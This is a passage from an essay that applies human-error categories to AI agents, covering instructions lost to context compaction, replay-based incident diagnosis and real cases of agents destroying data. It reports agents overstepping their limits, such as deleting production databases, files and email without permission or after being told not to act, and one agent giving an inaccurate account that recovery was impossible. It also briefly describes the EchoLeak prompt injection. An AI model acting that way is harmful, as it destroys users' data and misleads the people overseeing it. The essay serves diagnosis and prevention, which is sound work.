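Newer models still show something similar when they copy. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro on strings that fitted easily into their input. Each string was a block of 4 to 10 symbols repeated to a length of 1,000 symbols, with some symbols then changed at random. The models copied a string correctly less often when more of its blocks were left intact. The paper suggests that a model finds its place partly by looking for a stretch of the source that matches what it has just written, then continues from there. If the same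 stretch occurs several times, the model may continue from the wrong one. In a small model that the researchers trained to study this, attention went to the correct position and also, at regular intervals, to wrong positions nearby.

Norman's driver, who missed the turn-off to the fish store, failed in a similar way where two routes shared a road. But the driver's habit came from long practice, while the copying errors can arise from a resemblance within the text alone. The evidence supports only calling these errors "capture-like", and neither experiment tested agents that were issuing commands.

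The closest case from tool use could be a slip or a mistake. In *Do Rule-Based Tools Help LLMs Translate Endangered Uralic Languages* (2026), models calling a set of linguistic tools sent "en", the code for English, 74,449 times where it was invalid. The share of supported codes ranged from 11.5 to 74.5 per cent across models. The most familiar code may have displaced the right one. But the models may also have lacked the right code. For Komi-Zyrian, they tried "kv", "kom", "kz" and others before any of them reached "kpv". That looks like guessing, which would make the error a knowledge-based mistake. It would be a slip only if the agent had already named the correct code and then sent "en".

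### Instructions that lose force

An instruction can stay in the context but stop affecting what the agent does. Albayaydh and colleagues report that web agents completed 40 to 50 per cent of short tasks, but less than 10 per cent of the same tasks when researchers embedded them in a longer history. The agents still had the necessary information, but they lost track of the objective and repeated themselves. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* reports a similar pattern for omissions, which occurred in 1.67 per cent of cases with excerpts shorter than 200 lines and in 47.4 per cent with excerpts of about 700 lines.

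Length does not always have this effect. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that the model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was still visible in an uncompressed context of 5,900 tokens. Some models accept a million tokens, however, so the result rules out only an early decline.

### Instructions that disappear

Context compaction can remove an instruction altogether. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is a routine part of long tasks, and agent software often triggers it well before the context is full.

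Chen tested whether agents still follow a rule after their context has been compacted. In each of nine scenarios, an agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, did a long stretch of unrelated work, and then received a request that the rule forbade. None of the seven models broke the rule when the full history was in the context. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of cases. The rate was 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4 per cent for Gemini-3.5-flash and zero for GLM-5.1.

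The missing rule, rather than the summary itself, caused the violations. On five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38 per cent when it left the rule out. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 per cent of cases when Chen deleted it from a summary by hand, and never when Chen put it back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found the same pattern in four areas of work chosen because violations were common there. Agents never overstepped their limits when the summary included those limits, but did so in 87 per cent of cases when it omitted them.

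Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. On five of the scenarios, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7 per cent of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53 per cent when it worked from DeepSeek's. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies that a model could not have guessed, but by only 6 for general safety norms that models tend to follow without being told, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Chen used tight word limits for the summaries, and looser limits preserved more rules. Rules in the system message, which the software kept out of the summary, did not decay.

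Other studies have counted how many rules survive summarising. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) had frontier models rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary dropped about one of the three rules, and about two were gone by the tenth. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) used the model Sonnet 4.6 to apply the summary prompt of the coding agent Claude Code to 20 real sets of agent instructions. Of the safety rules, 53 per cent remained after one round and 10 per cent after five.

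In real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover much of what it was asked to build from the files it has already written, but an instruction such as "don't touch the production settings" may appear only in the conversation. This also makes the loss easy to overlook for a developer who watches only the scores. For the two models with the largest contexts that the researchers could compare, scores hardly changed when they forced more frequent compaction. They also cite an earlier test, mostly on open models, in which about 17 per cent of user constraints survived. The constraints tested included a ban on deleting emails before the user confirmed, the kind of instruction at issue in the deleted inbox discussed later.

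Compaction can erase intermediate results as well as rules. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that software that summarises at fixed intervals may do so in the middle of a sub-task and remove information the model still needs. But going without compaction is often worse, because a session that outgrows its context fails. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), compaction raised a 27-billion-parameter model's success rate on long programming tasks by 12.3 percentage points.

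The agent as a whole received the rule and then lost it, so the loss can fairly be called the agent's lapse, even though the model that runs after the summary never receives the rule. Reason located lapses in storage, and an agent's storage includes the software that manages its context.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Agents do not get tired, because a model's parameters do not change between calls and the same context gives essentially the same probabilities. Performance can still decline over a session as the context grows or is summarised, which looks like fatigue. Starting a new session with the original instructions reverses the decline immediately. This restart is the only counterpart to rest breaks and similar measures recommended for human shift work.

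Agents also lack a motor system. A person's muscles can tremble or miss when carrying out an intention. Ordinary software carries out the actions a model writes as text, and the altered shell commands show that this software can garble an action too. Engineers can repair the software without changing the model, so it is worth checking before blaming the model for a slip.

The third difference is in how errors are detected. People sometimes catch a slip while they are making it, and Norman inferred from this that a separate monitor compares the action with the intention. Nobody has proved that language models have such a monitor. An agent may write "that was the wrong database" in its next step, but the same process writes both the error and the correction, the second time with the error in its context. The scores behind each token can help detect copying errors, which occur when the leading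 candidates are nearly tied. Zhang and colleagues used this to build an add-on, outside the model, that checks copied text token by token. It raised the average rate of exact copies in three small models from 51.9 to 70.3 per cent.

After a lapse, an agent may have no sign that anything is missing. Norman's informant who forgot the handkerchief could at least tell that they had forgotten something. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) observes that errors in a summary cannot be detected from the summary alone. If an agent loses the words "staging only", its context reads as if the engineer had never written them.

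## How can an investigator tell which kind of error an agent made?

Slips, lapses and mistakes differ in what the actor intended, but a log contains only text and commands, so an investigator has to infer the agent's plan from those. In the earlier example of the deleted orders database, a slip, a lapse, a mode error and a mistake all left the same successful delete command in the log.

### Four functions that can fail

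Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted accident analysis from fields such as aviation to AI agents. They look for causes in the system (its training, standing instructions and surrounding software), in the context (the task, tools and information) and in the agent's own functioning. They call failures of the last kind cognitive errors and sort them by function:

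- Observation: the agent misses an input or gives it too little attention.
- Understanding: it fails to see what an input means for the task.
- Decision-making: it chooses badly among possible actions.
- Action execution: it carries out the chosen actions improperly.

Their example is a coding agent that adds the payment service Stripe to a website. The agent could overlook a payment route that already exists and plan a duplicate. It could fail to realise that a subscription means billing customers repeatedly. It could build its own card form when Stripe's ready-made one is safer, or leave out error handling as it writes the code.

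Ezell and colleagues warn that these are analytic categories, which describe observable behaviour and suggest hypotheses but don't imply that an agent has a human-like mind. The same caution applies to calling an agent's error a slip or a mistake.

The four functions only partly match the older classes. Errors of understanding and decision-making are mostly mistakes, because the agent can carry out the resulting plan perfectly and still fail. Errors of execution are closest to slips, but the missing error handling is a slip or lapse only if the agent had planned to include it; otherwise it is a mistake. Observation errors could belong to several classes. An agent that overlooks which database it is connected to makes a mode error, while one that overlooks an instruction still in its context has something like a lapse.

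The framework fits worst when context compaction loses an instruction, because none of the framework's four functions is memory. The summarising software would probably count as a system factor.

Violations can also be hard to distinguish from errors. Researchers found that EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The first would be an error of understanding and the second would be closer to a violation, but the public record does not show which occurred.

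To settle such questions, they want developers to keep every component's inputs and outputs, including prompts, tool results, reasoning traces and commands. They also ask for the exact model version, its settings, and the state of each tool before and after the incident. For a suspected lapse, the most useful records are the history before each compaction and the summary that replaced it, because comparing them shows what the agent lost. These records may not last long. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some business customers had agreements that it would store nothing.

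### Comparing the reasoning trace with the tool call

If the agent decided in its trace to delete "orders-staging" but named "orders-prod" in the tool call, it probably slipped. If it named "orders-prod" in both, the fault lies in the plan or in something that happened before it.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how often a model's action contradicts its stated decision. Three models played poker and stated each decision on a labelled line before acting. The action contradicted that line in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program instead extracted the decision from the free-text reasoning, the rate appeared to be 26 per cent for Haiku and 22 per cent for Gemini. Most of that difference came from errors by the program, which often picked an option the model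 had considered and rejected. An investigator who skims a trace can make the same error and report a slip that never happened. Developers can reduce this risk by making agents state the action and its target in a fixed format before any destructive call.

Most of the poker errors arose earlier. Wang had Haiku write down its estimate of its chances, the cost of staying in, the rule for deciding and the decision. Of 653 wrong decisions that could be broken down this way, 38 per cent followed from a poor estimate, 33 per cent contradicted the rule the model had just written, and the rest were close calls. When an agent states the rule correctly, makes a decision that contradicts it and then acts on that decision, the error fits Reason's third form of rule-based mistake, the failure to apply a good rule, rather than a slip.

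The comparison is only as reliable as the trace, and traces leave things out. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites research in which models that used a hint mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time. Traces also continue after the model has settled on a choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had a model find its way through a small grid and interrupted its reasoning at many points to force a choice. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the trace. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), 58 per cent of the mismatches that detectors flagged between trace and answer were steps written after the answer had stabilised. The second half of a trace may therefore justify a choice the model has already made.

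Even so, the text of a trace can influence the action. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model reasoning taken from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to its own original move. A trace that argues for deleting production is therefore fairly good evidence of a bad plan, but a reason may have played a part even if the trace never mentions it. An investigator would recognise a violation by a trace that acknowledges a rule or a risk before the agent goes ahead. If the trace doesn't mention the rule, the agent may have lost it or may have known it and left it out.

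Traces may also be getting less informative. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed by mid-October 2026. OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces were still legible. Neither company, nor Anthropic, disclosed all five indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend, which include scores for how faithful traces are.

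### Why an apology is weak evidence

When a user asks an agent why it deleted data, the agent may reply that it ignored an instruction. The model writes this reply from the text now in its context, which includes the loss and the user's complaint. It has no record of the computation that produced the command, and it may not even have its own earlier reasoning. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) note in *Computation, Not Memory* that the standard chat format for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models removes earlier reasoning from the prompt by default. The reply can also misidentify the kind of error. "I ignored your rule" describes a violation, but if compaction had removed the rule from its context, the agent had a lapse.

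Models' explanations of their own answers can help predict their behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict its answers to similar questions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that explanations help people too, although how much depended on how the researchers constructed the similar questions. Larger models also do better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models proposed edits to a text that should change their own answer, and the edits did so 12 points more often with each doubling in model size.

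These experiments studied answers to questions rather than accounts of a disaster, and each checked the explanation against further behaviour. An investigator can likewise treat an agent's apology as a hypothesis and test it by running the agent again.

### Replaying the decision

In a replay, the investigator restores the context the agent had just before the decision and runs the same model on it many times. Software intercepts each tool call before it runs, so nothing is deleted. The share of runs that attempt the deletion shows how much the outcome depended on chance.

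Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used repeated runs to ask whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average outcome and the right one, so it is large when a model gives the same wrong answer each time. Variance is how much the outcomes scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same error and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

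To apply the formula to a deletion, an investigator can count a run as 1 if the agent deletes the database and 0 if it leaves the database alone. If p is the share of runs that end in deletion, the average outcome is p. The right outcome is 0, so bias² is p². The variance is p(1 − p), so the total error is p and the error-incoherence is 1 − p.

| | 3 deletions in 100 replays | 96 deletions in 100 replays |
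|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.0009 | 0.9216 |
| Variance | 0.0291 | 0.0384 |
| Total error | 0.03 | 0.96 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.97 | 0.04 |

With only two outcomes, error-incoherence gives the same information as the deletion rate. It becomes more useful if the investigator also records which database each run deleted. If all 96 deletions hit the same one, the figure stays at 0.04. If they are spread evenly over four databases, it rises to 0.40, which suggests that the agent reliably decided to delete a database but was unsure which one.

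If only 3 of 100 reruns end in a deletion, the same context usually leads to the right action, and the original run was unlucky. The error may have been a slip, or the agent may have reasoned its way to a bad plan in those three runs, which would make it a rare mistake. The investigator has to read the three traces to find out.

An error that an agent makes only rarely could well be a mistake rather than a slip, given the findings of Hägele and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on a single question, longer attempts varied more than shorter ones, though they were about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions,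 but no more consistent, and sometimes less, on the hardest ones. These models date from 2025, so the size of the effect in current agents is uncertain. But variation is clearly common when models work through hard problems, so an investigator can't conclude from it alone that an error was a slip.

Rare errors also need many replays. Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question, which was enough for their averages. But if an agent deletes the database in 3 per cent of runs, there is about a 40 per cent chance that 30 replays will show no deletions. Even 3 deletions in 100 replays would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 8 per cent.

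With 96 deletions in 100 replays, chance explains very little, but several kinds of error could recur this often. The most obvious is a mistake, such as a false belief about backups that the agent forms every time it reads the same context. A capture error will usually recur because it comes from a strong habit. In most of the copying errors that Zhang and colleagues studied, the model chose the token it rated most probable, so most of them would recur in a replay. A lapse recurs if the replay starts after the compaction, because every run lacks the same instruction. A mode error recurs as long as the settings file still points to the wrong database.

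Replaying the run from different starting points can distinguish some of these. Suppose the investigator keeps the written plan, which names "orders-staging", and replays only the tool call. If most replays still name "orders-prod", the agent has a recurring slip. If the investigator instead starts before the compaction, with the full history in context, and deletions fall from 96 to 5, the summary is the likely cause.

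Replaying one decision requires only the context and the model. Replaying what happens afterwards is harder because the investigator must also restore the files, servers and other programs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this using a fixed script instead of a model, with tools that failed at random. Runs restarted from identical snapshots departed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The restarted runs all agreed with one another, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. The snapshots had not recorded the position in the random number sequence that determined when tools failed, and saving it removed the differences. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that irreversible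 operations and changing external services limit replay.

### Changing one belief or restoring one instruction

To find out why the deletion recurs, the investigator can change one thing in the context and replay again. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes keeping every earlier step fixed, editing only what the model sees at the decision, and comparing repeated samples from the original and edited versions. For a suspected lapse, the edit restores the missing instruction, as Chen did when putting a deleted rule back into a summary. For a suspected false belief, the edit corrects the belief. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) applies this approach to claims an agent has made up, and counts a claim as the root cause only if removing it turns a wrong final answer into a right one.

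In the orders example, the investigator could restore "staging only", add a line showing that the connection leads to production, or state that no backup exists. If one of these edits cuts the deletions from 96 to 2, the action depended on that piece of information. This does not prove which kind of error it was, because adding "never delete production" might also stop an agent that had never received such an instruction and had planned badly. The investigator can call the error a lapse only if the records show that the agent received the instruction and then lost it.

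Any edit can change a decision, so the test needs a control. When Okcu and colleagues added one neutral sentence to a trace, the model's preferred move changed in 9.6 per cent of cases. A sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct usually changed the move, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95. The investigator should therefore use an edit that states a fact without recommending an action, and compare its effect with that of neutral text of the same length. Replaying from an altered step also lets chance affect every later step, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) points out, so one changed run proves little and the investigator should compare rates across repeated runs.

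*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) includes this kind of control in a test of how well models diagnose failures in a simulated online shop. A diagnosing model picks one step of a failed run and replaces the action there. The original agent then continues five times from the new action and five times from the original one, and the score is the difference in success rate. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. But Canale and Soulis caution that the step where a repair works may not be the step where the failure began. Looking up the database's name just before the deletion might rescue the run whether the agent had lost an instruction or misread its settings.

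If editing an agent's reasoning doesn't change its action, the result is also ambiguous, because the belief that was edited may still have caused the error. Mouseli and Moayedi gave two small models a task that involved moving unlocked files and leaving locked ones alone. They had the models reason about pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Neither model moved the locked file when given reasoning written for the correct history, but when given reasoning written for the history where it was unlocked, one model moved it in 43 of 114 pairs and the other in 41 of 104. When the researchers edited only the statements about the lock, the move changed in just one pair. The action seems to have followed the conclusion of the reasoning, which they had not edited. An investigator should therefore correct the belief before the reasoning starts and let the model reason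 again.

For the four versions of the deleted orders database, the tests should give roughly these results:

| Error | Plan and tool call | Replay | Edit that should prevent the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The plan names staging, the call names production | Rare if due to chance, frequent if due to a strong habit | None that only corrects a belief or restores an instruction |
| Lapse | Both include production | Frequent after compaction, rarer before it | Restoring "staging only" |
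| Mode error | The call fits the plan, but the plan assumes a test system | Frequent | Showing which system is connected |
| Mistake | Both name production | Often frequent, but can scatter after long reasoning | Correcting the false belief or the bad rule |

### The hindsight objection

Some safety researchers doubt that such a classification is worth making. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, argue that "human error" is a label people apply after an accident, when they already know the outcome. In the experiments they review, people judged the same decision more harshly when told it had ended badly, and anaesthetists did this when rating other anaesthetists' care. People also overestimate what others could have known, even after a warning about this bias. As a result, investigations tend to stop at the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

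Blaming the agent can hide a faulty design. In 1947, when investigators were blaming military air crashes on pilot error, the psychologists Fitts and Jones found that the cockpit layout led pilots to misread instruments and operate the wrong controls. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) concludes that human error is not a well-defined category and that attributing it is a social process. It treats mode errors as errors by the designer. Investigators who conclude that "the model made a mistake" could close an inquiry before anyone asks why a test agent had the password to the production database.

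Hindsight may also make people and models seem better at diagnosing agents' errors than they are. Canale and Soulis compared models that studied a complete run, knowing it had failed, with models that watched the run unfold and could intervene once. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosis afterwards but the weakest of five live supervisors, scoring 14.5 points lower on the same runs. Hindsight probably explains only part of the gap, since live supervisors could act only before irreversible steps and were penalized for interrupting.

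According to Woods and Cook, people misremember what they knew before an outcome, but an agent's saved context preserves exactly what it had to work from. Reviewers can read that context mixed in with others from runs that ended well, without being told how any of the runs ended.

The objection is strong against using "error" as a verdict, but much weaker against using the kind of error to choose a repair. Woods and Cook themselves write that researchers can often predict what kinds of error people will make in a given setting, though not when or how many. Fitts and Jones relied on such a distinction, because a misread instrument calls for a better display and a wrongly operated control for a better layout. In *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior*, Bolton (2017) separates how an error looks from why it happened. He notes that designers use Reason's scheme, which deals with why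 errors happen, to find and remove the conditions that encourage them.

In the orders example, checking the call against the plan would address the slip, keeping instructions out of the summary would address the lapse, and clearly displaying the connected system would address the mode error. None of these fixes would stop the mistake. An engineer can choose among them without deciding whether the agent, its developer or the person who wrote the settings file was to blame.

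## What kind of error were the documented destructive agent actions?

Most published accounts of agents destroying data come from the people who lost it. They usually include the request, the destructive command and what the agent wrote afterwards, which is often enough to tell whether the command matched the plan. It is harder to tell what the agent believed, meaning what its plan took for granted. The accounts seldom include the full context or the reasoning trace, so outsiders cannot reproduce the decision.

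### A folder that did not exist

The best-documented case is *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, from July 2025. According to a report in the database, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to rename a directory and move its contents into a new sub-directory. The agent pointed out that it could not rename the directory it was working in, so it proposed creating the new directory and then moving the files. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files. Gupta could not recover the overwritten files.

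The likely mechanism is the way a move command handles a missing destination folder. If no folder has the name given, the command can treat that name as a new filename. The first file moved then takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before.

This case is a mode error because Gupta had asked for the move, and the commands would have done what he wanted if the folder had existed. The classification does not depend on the agent's explanation, because Gupta published what he presents as the full record of the session.

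The agent's explanation was only half right. In its final message, reproduced in a reader discussion on Frontpage, the agent blamed the failed command and concluded that the moves had "sent your files to an unknown location". But if the moves had overwritten the files, there was no location to search.

One could also call this a rule-based mistake. "A command that reports no error has worked" is a good rule most of the time, and the agent may have applied it where it did not fit. The better label depends on what the agent could see. If the failure appeared in its context and it misread the output, "mode error" is better. If nothing appeared, the agent drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion, and "rule-based mistake" fits better. The agent's message suggested that the command had "likely failed silently", and one participant in the Frontpage discussion had used tools that did not tell the model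 whether a terminal command had failed. The operators at Three Mile Island similarly had no direct indication that their relief valve was stuck open.

### 614 folders that led somewhere else

In September 2026 a developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analysed historical stock options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of eleven repair jobs went well, and the last was to rebuild the "mirror", the set of copies used for testing.

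Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the agent then found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. These led to the live project, and the script followed them.

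Its log recorded 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The developer says the other 48,218, about 87 per cent of the total, belonged to the live project and disappeared in 103 seconds. The script also damaged the folder where Git, a version-control program, keeps a project's history. Git could still list thousands of filenames, but their contents were gone, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

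The error is best classified as a rule-based mistake. Going through a folder's sub-folders and deleting their contents is a good way to empty an ordinary folder. The agent meant to delete the old mirror and wrongly believed that it contained only ordinary folders, so it wrote and ran a script that would have worked if that were true.

By the developer's analysis, the script erased the files behind the junctions but left the junctions themselves in place, which leaves some doubt about the type of error. The junctions may have survived as a side effect of how the script looped through folders. Or the agent may have written a line to spare them, in which case it knew about them but failed to apply that knowledge in the rest of the script, and the error would be closer to a slip or a lapse. InternetUA's account supports the simpler explanation, that the agent did not recognise the folders as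 links, but examining the script would settle the question.

The developer's account is the only source for the scale of the loss. Antipov notes that nobody had independently confirmed it, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the original Reddit post has since disappeared.

### The PocketOS volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, describes how the company lost its production database in April 2026. Crane was using the coding tool Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment. When it found a credential that did not match, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway.

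To do this, the agent needed an API token, which is a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete storage. The agent sent one request with the operation "volumeDelete" and the identifier of one volume. Nine seconds later, the production database was gone, and apparently its backups were too.

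Crane restored the service from a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers arriving to collect cars, and he spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway eventually recovered the data.

Accounts of the incident differ over whose credential the agent used, but both Crane and Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describe a Railway token stored on the user's machine. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) adds that the token gave access to the whole account.

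Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect a master key. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required. The narrower tokens he lists are limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, not to a type of operation. Crane's complaint that a token for managing domains could delete a database is therefore still partly valid. Crane's account of the backups was too pessimistic. Railway kept separate disaster copies off site, and the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable.

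When Crane questioned the agent, it wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether environments shared the volume. If that is right, the agent did what it planned, but the plan rested on a false belief about what the volume contained. Crane had also not asked for any deletion, so the agent would have exceeded its authority even if the volume had served only staging. "Mode error" therefore does not cover the case. "Knowledge-based mistake" fits better, because the agent was reasoning about an unfamiliar fault with incomplete knowledge of how Railway's environments worked.

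Crane's reading is harsher. He presents the agent's reply as a confession that it had broken every safety rule it had been given, which would make the deletion a violation. One rule the agent quoted prohibits destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a storage volume is not a Git command, so the action broke the spirit of that rule but not its wording. More importantly, the agent listed the rules only after the loss, in answer to a question that invited self-criticism. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to treat the details with caution because some come from the chatbot. Crane's post contains no trace of the agent considering the rule before it sent the request.

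A slip is possible but less likely. The agent could have had a staging volume's identifier in its context and sent the production one instead. Its reply is evidence against this, and so is its effort to find a token, which shows that it meant to delete something.

The deletion may also have been a familiar remedy, which would make the mistake rule-based. In the support-forum post *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo reports asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent deleted the Postgres database, set up a new one and replaced the disk with an empty one. The lost disk held about 400 megabytes of backups from a production database. Deleting and rebuilding is a quick way to repair a scratch system, and both agents used deletion to deal with a connection or login problem, although nobody had asked them to solve it that way.

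### Forgotten or disobeyed?

In the two best-known cases, the user had told the agent not to act. An agent that acts anyway may have lost the instruction (a lapse), misjudged what it covers (a mistake), or taken it into account and gone ahead regardless (a violation). None of these labels fits well if the instruction was still in the context but no longer had much effect on the agent's behavior.

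Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to sort her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts. After the agent did well on a small "toy" inbox, she gave it her real one and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails in bulk. Yue sent four messages from her phone in about three minutes, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", and then ran to the computer to end the process by hand.

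The agent's commands matched its plan, which rules out a slip. In comments alongside the commands, it wrote that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, and that it would keep looping until it had cleared everything old.

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. That would make the error a lapse. The keep list fits this explanation because it suggests that the agent still had the description of the work and had lost only the instruction to wait. Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in summaries of coding sessions.

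But Yue inferred the cause. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports it as her belief, and CoClaw cautions in an analysis of the case that nothing in the public record independently confirms it. The summary that replaced the history would be the decisive evidence.

Blogshop's *‘Rookie Mistake’* gives a slightly different version, in which the agent fell back on its earlier instructions for the toy inbox. If Yue had approved deletions in the toy inbox during the same session, the agent may have thought that approval covered the real inbox too. That would be a mistake about its authority rather than a lapse, although losing the newer instruction would have made the mistake much easier to make.

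The case for calling the deletions a violation rests on the agent's apology. Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that the agent later acknowledged violating Yue's instructions. But it could have written the same apology after a lapse, because any complaint from Yue about the missing approval would have put the approval rule back into its context.

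Compaction cannot explain why the agent kept going after the stop messages, because those messages were new. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current run of commands, in which case the model neither forgot nor disobeyed them. CoClaw treats the ability to stop an agent and the need for user approval as separate problems, and they need separate explanations here too.

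The damage is also uncertain. Particle.news reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) reports only an attempt. Gmail normally keeps messages in the trash for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover any that the agent put there.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app by describing what he wanted to an agent on the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the production database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) says the project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time. SaaStr had told the agent to make no changes, and says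 it gave eleven warnings in capital letters.

This case looks like the strongest candidate for a violation. Even if compaction removed an instruction given days earlier, each repetition would put it back into the context. If the agent kept changing code soon after a fresh warning, it can hardly have lost the instruction. It also probably didn't think the database was still open to changes, since this code freeze covered actions as well. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running commands without permission.

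The evidence is still thin. SaaStr does not give the times of the eleven warnings, so the last one before the deletion could have been minutes or days old. The admission came after the deletion and has the same weakness as the apologies in the other cases. No published trace shows the agent considering the freeze before it acted. The freeze also existed only as text. Replit had no planning mode that prevented the agent from making changes, and SaaStr concluded that enforcing a freeze on the platform was impossible.

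SaaStr reports that the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, and then ran destructive commands. If it concluded that the database was already empty, it would have expected the commands to destroy no data, and the deletion would be a knowledge-based mistake.

The deletion could instead have been a mode error. Replit used a single database for development and live data, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote in a post quoted by Dhaka Stream that an agent "in development" had deleted production data. If the agent took the database for a development copy, it made the same mistake as its users at SaaStr, who had assumed that development and live data were separate.

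After the deletion, the agent falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that he could not roll back. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's documentation, which described a rollback that covers database changes, and SaaStr did recover its data. SaaStr accuses the agent of having "lied", in quotation marks, but also notes that the agent had no access to that documentation. A false belief about the platform therefore explains the claim at least as well as an attempt to deceive. The claim nearly did more harm than the deletion, because Lemkin at first believed it.

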